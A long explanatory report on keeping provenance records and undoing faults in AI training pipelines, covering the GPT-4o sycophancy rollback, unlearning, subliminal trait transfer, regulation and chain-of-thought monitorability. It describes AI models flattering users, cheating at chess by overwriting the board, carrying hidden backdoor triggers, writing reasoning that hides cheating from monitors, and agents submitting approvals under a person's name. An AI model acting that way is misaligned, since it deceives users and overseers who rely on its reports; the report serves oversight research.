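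The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Restoring the old weights also removed the useful parts of the update, since OpenAI couldn't take out only the changes that had caused the sycophancy.

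OpenAI said in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later changed its acceptance process so that problems with personality, deception or reliability can block a release. Testers' impressions alone can now block a release, even when the user trial looks good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some releases. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information about the changes.

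### Retraining without the suspect data

A company that wants to keep later improvements can repeat the training without the bad data. Retraining from the beginning takes a lot of computation. According to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024), training Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, took about 1.7 million GPU-hours. That is about a week of continuous computation on 10,000 GPUs.

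It can take less compute to start from the last checkpoint before the model saw any of the suspect data. Abdullah X (2025) built a system for this in *Unlearning at Scale*. During the original training, the system logs the examples in each small batch, the random seed, the learning rate and the step number. To remove some examples, it loads the clean checkpoint and repeats the later steps, replacing each removed example with a blank one of zero weight, which keeps all the other examples in their original positions.

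In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, every number in the result matched the result of a separate run of the same procedure. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in the shared code could have affected both. Each test used only one GPU, while large training runs use thousands.

Deleting the examples and closing the gaps produced different weights, because the remaining examples then fell into different batches. Several models could therefore count as "the model trained without this data", so the log should record which procedure produced the replacement.

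The cost depends on where the suspect examples are. If *m* of them are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the first is probably near the beginning, and the expected share of training to repeat is about

$$
\frac{m}{m+1}.
$$

That is half the training for one removed example and 95% for 20. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the data from the 2.8-billion-weight model's training, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. In a test on a smaller model, the removed examples were all near the end of training, and the replay covered only 41% of the steps. A company that lets a program add training data without human review can therefore avoid much of the replay by training on that data last and saving a checkpoint just before it.

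### Designing a model for removal

Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining cheaper by changing how the model is built. Their method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into separate groups, called shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save the weights before each new slice.
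4. To answer a question, combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.

Only one of these models was trained on any given example. If someone asks for an example to be removed, the company reloads the weights saved before that model reached the example's slice and retrains it from there without the example.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed eight removals from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. The speedup was much less than twentyfold partly because eight random examples fall into about seven different shards, each of which needs some retraining. On a dataset of house numbers, SISA processed 18 removals 2.45 times as fast as full retraining. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases.

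The method worked less well on ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task. It was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had trained on too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop to about 2 points. A large language model would probably lose accuracy for the same reason if its developers split its training data 20 ways.

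Adapters, small sets of weights added in some fine-tuning, are a more practical way to isolate an update. Deleting an adapter restores the original model exactly. But if the company trains a second adapter while the first is switched on, deleting the first no longer cleanly undoes its update, because the second depends on it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some of a model's weights for one topic, biology, from the start of training. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, which were switched off while the model learned from text labelled as non-biology. Setting the reserved weights to zero then removed most of the biology and left the rest of the model largely intact. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. Developers have to choose the topic before training, so the method can't help with a fault that nobody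 foresaw.

### Subtracting a weight difference

If staff have the checkpoints from just before and just after the bad training, they can subtract a share *α* of the difference from the current weights:

$$
w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{now}} - \alpha\,(w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{before}}).
$$

If there has been no training since, *α* = 1 restores the old checkpoint. In the one-weight example, the right share is a half because the second step halved the influence of the first, which gives 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. In a real model, the right share varies from weight to weight and nobody knows it. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses an earlier checkpoint to estimate the direction in which the unwanted data moves the weights. It can also add a second correction to protect what the model should keep.

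In tests on image models in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), stronger subtraction removed more of an unwanted task but also did more damage to tasks the model was meant to keep. Subtracting a weight difference calculated from another model at full strength lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by 35.2 points and on two tasks meant to be kept by 4.5 and 6.7 points. At half strength, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on the other two. Above full strength, accuracy on all three tasks fell together. Subtracting a difference calculated from the same model lowered accuracy on the other tasks by about half as much.

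The results can also be erratic. In robot-control models, *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports that subtraction reduced the success rate to 0% for three of four unwanted skills and left the fourth at 100%. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) compared several ways of subtracting unwanted traits from language models, and one suppressed the traits very well but in some cases left the model almost unable to solve school maths problems. The company should therefore run its full set of tests after a subtraction, as it would for any other new version.

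### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

In the strict sense, *machine unlearning* produces a model that could have come from training without the unwanted data. SISA meets this standard. For large language models, the term usually refers to methods that adjust the finished weights and take less compute. *Gradient ascent*, for example, reverses the training step so that the model's error on the unwanted data grows. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic in a random direction and is meant to preserve its activity on everything else.

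A model can stop giving certain answers without losing the knowledge behind them. Researchers can test for this by training the model on a little of the forgotten material and asking about the rest. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tried this with five unlearning methods on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. After training on 10% or 30% of the forgotten examples, the models recovered much of what they had known about the rest. Most recovered some knowledge even after training on harmless data. In a pipeline that keeps updating its model, a later update could therefore bring back the fault without containing any of the bad data.

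Shilov and colleagues found that after RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text to return to its original level, while a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects needed 92 million. If RMU had erased the knowledge, one would expect similar figures. The gap between unlearning and leaving data out grows with model size, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

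This may be because unlearning mostly changes the strongest patterns in the model's internal activity and leaves the weaker ones alone. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that retraining restores the strong patterns first.

Training a behaviour away with examples of better behaviour may have the same weakness. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, concludes that even gradient ascent, which is meant to remove knowledge, mainly teaches the model to act as if it had forgotten when it sees the unwanted material. The review adds that this may be enough if the model only has to avoid certain answers in normal use. The provenance record should then describe the fault as suppressed, and staff should retest for it after every later weight update.

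### Listing everything that descends from a bad checkpoint

By the time a company restores an old checkpoint, the bad one may have written training data for other models or graded other changes. The invented company, for example, discovers a fault in checkpoint A, which it had trained from a base model called P. Its log contains these six artifacts:

| Artifact | How it was made | Descends from A? |
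|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | Trained from P on faulty data | This is the bad checkpoint |
| Checkpoint B | Further training of A | Yes, through its weights |
| Dataset C | 20,000 answers written by A | Yes, through A's outputs |
| Model D | A small model from another company, trained on C | Yes, through C |
| Harness change E | Accepted because A, as evaluator, preferred it | Yes, through A's verdict |
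| Checkpoint F | Trained from P on answers written by people | No |

The descendants of A are B, C, D and E. A program can find them by searching for every record that names A as a parent, data source or evaluator, then repeating the search for each artifact it finds until nothing new appears. If the log recorded only the lineage of weights, staff would find B but miss the other three.

A descendant isn't necessarily faulty. Another evaluator can judge change E again, and the company can keep it if it passes. Checkpoint B is harder to salvage because its weights came from A's, so the safest option is to repeat B's training from P. People can read the answers in dataset C and delete the bad ones, but the fault may have no visible trace in the text.

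Rolling back GPT-4o could have left behind user feedback on the withdrawn version. Users may have given its flattering answers a thumbs-up over the several days it was in use, and training a later model on those ratings would still favour flattery.

### Goblins in OpenAI's models

A verbal habit in OpenAI's models outlasted the setting that had encouraged it. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company found in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more common with GPT-5.4.

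ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

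The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when those instructions were absent. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model's outputs, including those that mention goblins, become examples for later training. It found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used these words even more than GPT-5.4. It may have picked up the habit from the data, the reward or both. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to discourage mentions of goblins, which suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights.

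### Traits in data that looks clean

OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin". In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on a trait through data that doesn't mention it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
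2. The teacher continues thousands of random number sequences, such as "378, 232, 489".
3. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In one test, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it fell to about 13% when the test omitted the system prompt used in training. The effect also depended on the size of the student's adapter, and it disappeared when training updated all the student's weights.

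More worrying traits can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name or no name.

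The students in these two experiments learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. When students learned from only the numbers, the backdoor needed 50 times as much data and reached 17% at best. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't estimate how often it happens in commercial training.

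A teacher model's traits are much more likely to transfer to a student that shares its base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. The usual explanation is that learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, which also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits if both started from the same weights.

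But a different base does not guarantee safety. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student. Among small Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student had the same base, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two bases differed in starting weights and training data order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though some gains were much larger, up to 61 points. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when the student trained all its weights, contrary to Nief and colleagues' finding.

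When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that detected and blocked hidden traits in its tests, but a company can't yet assume such a method will catch every trait.

The record for each dataset should therefore name the exact checkpoint that generated it, that checkpoint's base model, and the instructions it was given. The instructions matter because the teacher model that was fond of wolves had ordinary weights and got its preference entirely from a prompt. In the invented case, dataset C is most dangerous to models that share base P with A. Model D has a different base, so it is less likely to have picked up a hidden trait from C, but the company should still test it. The company should also discard C, even if every answer in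 it looks harmless, and use the restored checkpoint to generate a new set.

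## What do laws and regulators require?

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it changes a product already on the market, which slows updates to software that improves with new data. If the manufacturer includes a *predetermined change control plan* in its application for the device, the FDA reviews future changes and the tests they must pass as part of that application. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application. FDA staff explained in a webinar that this rule comes from section 515C of the federal law on medical devices and applies to every type of device.

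A predetermined change control plan is the closest official counterpart to an acceptance gate. Under the FDA's latest guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan has three parts. The table applies them to a hypothetical program that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue.

| Part | What it covers | Entry for the invented program |
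|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain the model every three months on new scans from the same types of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change | Test on 500 new scans with bleeding and 1,500 without. Release automatically if the model finds at least 92% of bleeds and gives false alarms on at most 10% of the other scans |
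| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and safeguards | Benefit: fewer missed bleeds. Risk: false alarms delay other patients. Safeguard: keep the previous version ready to restore |

Suppose the first retrained model finds 470 of the 500 bleeds (94%) and gives 135 false alarms (9%). It meets both limits, so the manufacturer can release it under the plan. The second finds 480 bleeds (96%) but gives 180 false alarms (12%), which exceeds the false-alarm limit. The plan doesn't authorize its release, even though some radiologists might prefer it to the first.

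A third model also detects skull fractures. This change is outside the plan however well the model scores because, as Healthcare Dive reports, updates must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer must then assess the change under the ordinary rules, which IntuitionLabs says don't always require a new application. A small change to the screen layout might not need one, but a new diagnosis very probably would.

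The FDA allows automatic updates to medical devices, but the manufacturer's plan has to state whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether every device gets the same update. If each hospital's copy adapts to local patients, the copies will become different from one another, and an investigator will need to know which version each hospital was running.

The guidance also calls for a version history and a new device identifier for each new version, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The plan submitted to the FDA has its own title and version number (RAPS, 2024). Like "rule version 3" in the record of change 417, the version number shows which limits applied at the time.

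The FDA Group adds that the impact assessment should compare the unmodified device with versions that each contain only one change, and should also discuss the changes' cumulative effect. Discussing the cumulative effect might have caught the duplicate customers, since the retry rule and the database tool did harm only in combination.

The FDA could hardly approve a plan for the invented company's gate, even if its agent were a medical device. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, but the company's gate accepts any edit that helps the agent solve more tasks. A plan could cover something narrower, such as varying the number of retries for read-only commands between zero and three. But a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine is useful because it finds edits that nobody listed beforehand.

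### Logs and planned changes in the EU

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. After an amendment in July 2026, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

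The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use, and spot situations that may lead to a "substantial modification" (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). A log of operations could meet much of this requirement without recording provenance. For example, it might show that the agent repeated a command at 10:05, but not that the gate accepted the retry rule at 09:52. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends also tracking experiments, data versions, and a run identifier that lets engineers reconstruct how they produced a model. This is engineering advice on how to comply, and Article 12 doesn't list those records.

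Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The organization using the system has the same minimum, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If someone discovers a fault after two years, an investigator may therefore have a full description of the system but no log of what it did.

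A substantial modification requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

This resembles the FDA's scheme, but the outside check can be much weaker. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that wants to make the changes may be the only one that has reviewed the list.

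### Do these rules reach an AI company's internal pipeline?

If an AI company lets agents edit their own harness and train the next model, neither the FDA's scheme nor the EU's high-risk rules would normally apply. Writing code and doing AI research are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. The high-risk rules could apply if the pipeline changed a high-risk product already in use, such as a program that screens job applicants.

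The EU imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet them. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to document each model and to keep earlier versions of that documentation until ten years after the model's release. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. A company could meet all these commitments without being able to identify which program accepted a particular edit.

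Regulators in several places have settled on having developers publish a safety framework and follow it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning outcomes that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage (Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*). The law also covers models used only inside a company, and developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But it doesn't require a record of each change to those models or to the agents built on them.

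In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that California will still need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research. State lawmakers addressed this on 7 December 2026 by proposing a package of bills that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and strengthen human oversight, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

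Neither the EU's rules nor SB 53 requires a company to log every change its internal pipeline accepts. SOC 2 and SLSA aren't laws either, though customers may ask for evidence of change management through a SOC 2 audit, and a company can choose to adopt SLSA.

### Bills in the US Congress

None of the federal bills pending in December 2026 is law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the next Congress begins on 3 January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

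The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers internal use but not individual changes. Large developers would send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. They would also have to publish a report before releasing a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. Since "deploy" means making a model available to third parties, an edit to an agent that only the company's own staff use wouldn't count.

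Two other provisions would give companies a reason to keep provenance records. An annual auditor would have access to all records reasonably necessary to check whether the company followed its own framework. The company would also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and these incidents include unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights. A company whose agents update weights automatically can't easily recognize an unauthorized update without a list of the authorized ones. But the bill sets retention periods only for audit reports and for material that companies redact from publications, and its *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) mentions no log of changes.

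Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the new version with two others:

- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent organizations to verify companies' practices.
- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
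- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating automatic acceptance. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as letting the center ban fully automated AI research. The center might then need evidence of who accepted which changes, and a company with Bashi AI's records couldn't supply it. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The draft was still open to change when its sponsors published an outline in November and asked for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

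*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes more direct reporting on the pipelines themselves. Developers would confidentially disclose each quarter how far they have automated their research and how people oversee that work, and would report material changes within four business days. The disclosures would centre on figures that an auditor can check. The share of changes accepted without human approval would be an obvious candidate, and an auditor could check it by sampling the provenance log, but the proposal doesn't specify such a log.

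The White House has moved faster than Congress on external audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But auditors can examine only the records a company has kept.

### Should logs be compulsory?

The main argument for a legal duty to keep logs is that a company otherwise decides how much evidence will exist after an accident. Bashi AI could reconstruct its approvals only because Manji looked before Claude Code had deleted the transcripts. Manji wanted to know what had happened, but a company facing a lawsuit might prefer not to find out. A fixed retention period would remove that choice, and common log fields would let investigators compare incidents at different companies.

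Cost is a weaker objection than it looks, at least for the short record. Suppose each record takes 10 kilobytes, a generous allowance for a page of text. At 30,000 changes a day, a year of records would take up

$$
30{,}000 \times 365 \times 10\ \text{kB} \approx 110\ \text{GB},
$$

which is less than one checkpoint of the 70-billion-weight model. The larger costs are storing the files that the records point to and paying people to examine them. A small company would also have to build the logging system, which is a reason to limit a duty to the largest developers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation would.

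Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a complete log contains customers' data and trade secrets. The July FRONTIER text would let companies require auditors to read material on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Those limits protect secrets, but they also make it hard for an auditor to run an independent analysis of millions of changes. The company could provide a secure on-site computer for the analysis, though the auditor would need some assurance that the data on it was complete. Merkle roots sent outside the company in advance would help provide that assurance.

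Critics also worry that companies will log whatever the law names and learn little from it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and a log of system events can miss all of these. At Bashi AI, for example, agents submitted 71 approvals under the lead's name, which would have satisfied a law that required the name of each approver. To avoid this, the law would have to require the kind of separate decision record that Manji recommends.

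Penalties affect how seriously companies take such a duty. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post on an earlier federal draft, warns that AI companies could treat the fines as a "cost of doing business". The July FRONTIER text caps fines for most breaches at $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million, which is about 7% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 0.7% for one that earns $50 billion. An order to stop using the pipeline until its records were fixed would probably motivate the larger company more than the fine.

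## What can a complete and honest log still not reveal?

Suppose the invented company follows every recommendation so far, and its log has an accurate, unaltered entry for every attempt. As discussed earlier, an investigator still couldn't tell from the log whether an approval under a person's account was an agent's decision, or whether a gain of three tasks was luck. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that even someone with a full log needs an independent way to judge whether the logged actions were correct.

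### The reason for a proposal

Record 417 lists dropped connections as the reason for the retry rule. The entry is accurate if the generator wrote that explanation, but the generator may have proposed the rule because of something else.

In a simple example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked for its method, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

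Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a log can store it. It is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards because the model can use it to reach the answer. To test how complete it is, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

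In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with downloadable weights and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The exact figures are uncertain, since three ways of scoring the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Which text the company stores also matters. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. But customers can't always get the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI's reasoning models returned only summaries of it, and some of Anthropic's models omitted it by default.

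In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared models' written reasoning with their internal activity. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from that activity, and had another model predict it from the text written so far. On easier questions that mainly required recall, the probe could identify the answer long before the other model could identify it from the text. On harder science questions, the two predictions improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but at less similar rates for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

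This fits earlier findings, summarized in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A current model can probably come up with a retry rule easily, so it may have chosen the rule before writing its reasons.

A model's reasoning can be wrong even when the model needs it to reach its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school maths problems often come with invalid steps, especially on harder problems. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which penalizing bad reasoning during training led models to cheat while writing harmless-looking reasoning. A company that wants its logged reasoning to stay useful should therefore not train the generator to make that reasoning look good.

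The UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models and found that overseeing them through their visible reasoning is getting harder (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*) also expect this oversight to get harder as models become more capable, partly because better pretraining lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down.

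The best response is to treat a stated reason as a claim to test. For change 417, staff could rerun the benchmark with a connection that never drops. If the retry rule no longer helps, dropped connections were the reason it worked, regardless of why the generator proposed it.

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked such claims on a larger scale. They collected 400 attempts by four models at real software tasks. Another model extracted every checkable statement about the task or the original code from the reasoning, an average of 191 per attempt. At least 9.6% were false. A false statement is a poor warning sign by itself, because 96.7% of the successful attempts contained at least one. But the researchers traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to particular false statements. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the existing code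 handled every email field in a series, when it handled only the first two.

The researchers then replayed attempts with one of these statements corrected just before the agent submitted its patch, and the agent repaired the related fault in 89% of cases. This is weaker evidence of cause than it seems, because the correction also points the agent towards the fault and might have helped even if the original statement had played no part.

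A generator could also have an aim that it never writes down. Testing the stated reason for one change won't expose this aim, but a pattern across many proposals, including rejected ones, might.

### The meaning of a weight change

For a weight update, the log can identify the old and new checkpoints and the training data, but the difference between the checkpoints is billions of numbers. *Model diffing* is the attempt to describe that difference in terms people can understand. Researchers usually give both models the same text and compare their *activations*, the numbers each model computes while processing it.

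One tool for this is a *crosscoder*. It learns a single list of features for both models, where a feature might represent an apology or an error message, and it rebuilds each model's activations from a small number of these features. If *h<sub>m</sub>* is the activation of model *m* and *ĥ<sub>m</sub>* is the rebuilt version, training minimizes the total error

$$
\sum_m \lVert h_m - \hat h_m \rVert^2.
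$$

Each feature has a separate set of numbers, *d*, for each model, which describes how the feature contributes to that model's activations. The size of *d* shows how strongly the model uses the feature. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains a score based on these sizes. For feature *j*,

$$
r_j = \frac{\lVert d_{j,\text{new}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{j,\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_{j,\text{new}} \rVert}.
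$$

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means almost only the new model uses it. If the invented company had trained its model to retry failed commands, an investigator might find a feature with a score of 0.9 that activates whenever a command fails. The investigator would work out what the feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

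According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), comparing original and fine-tuned models has revealed changes such as emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly well beyond that task. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts mechanisms the model already has. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports the finding in its title and mentions a method that needs no list of features. The method exaggerates the differences between two models' predictions, so that a rare new behaviour appears often enough for people to notice.

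But a standard crosscoder tends to miss features that only one model has, because features that help rebuild both models' activations reduce its reconstruction error more (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026). Those are the features an investigator most wants to find. One common way of limiting the number of active features can also make a shared feature look new. A routine update may combine many kinds of training data, so its traces could be harder to read than those of the narrow training in these experiments.

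For now, model diffing is most useful for deciding what to test. For example, if it turns up a feature related to failed commands, staff can write tests in which repeating a command does harm. But a diff that finds nothing doesn't show that the update was harmless.

### Shared blind spots

A log can show that both the generator and a second model checked a change, but not how likely the two were to miss the same fault. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. More generally, if each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is

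$$
p^2 + r\,p(1-p).
$$

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If two checks each missed 10% of faults and their misses had a correlation of 0.77, about 7.9% of faults would get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.2, the figure would be 2.8%. This is only an illustration, because forecasting errors may not resemble missed software faults.

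Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although the companies had announced no connection. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

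Majority voting doesn't remove shared errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Code review systems that report a fault only if several AI reviewers find it can likewise discard a correct warning from one reviewer. If a program can reproduce the fault, running that program is better than counting votes.

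A model used as an evaluator may also prefer its own text. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias after allowing for other influences on the scores. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

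*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many studies confuse bias with quality. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right every time. Knowing who wrote each answer is therefore not enough to show that a judge was biased. Someone has to check the answers by another method, such as running the code.

The company can measure the blind spots that its generator and evaluator share. It could collect 200 faulty changes from the generator, mix them with good ones, and count how many the evaluator catches. If the evaluator catches 90% of faults in general but only 60% of the generator's, the company should look for another evaluator. However, this test covers only faults that someone has already found. Evaluators that work in different ways, such as a model, a set of tests and a person, are less likely to miss the same unknown fault.

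### Old validations and gradual drift

Change 417 passed its tests on 4 May, when the agent had no tool for writing to the customer database. The agent gained one after the gate accepted change 419. Record 417 was still accurate, but its test results were no longer good evidence that the retry rule was safe.

Ding and colleagues call this kind of problem *audit debt*. They are mainly concerned with agents that store lessons from past work and reuse them. A lesson that was sound when the agent learned it may become misleading when conditions change. The agent relies on the old check each time it reuses a lesson, without repeating the check, so the number of untested assumptions grows.

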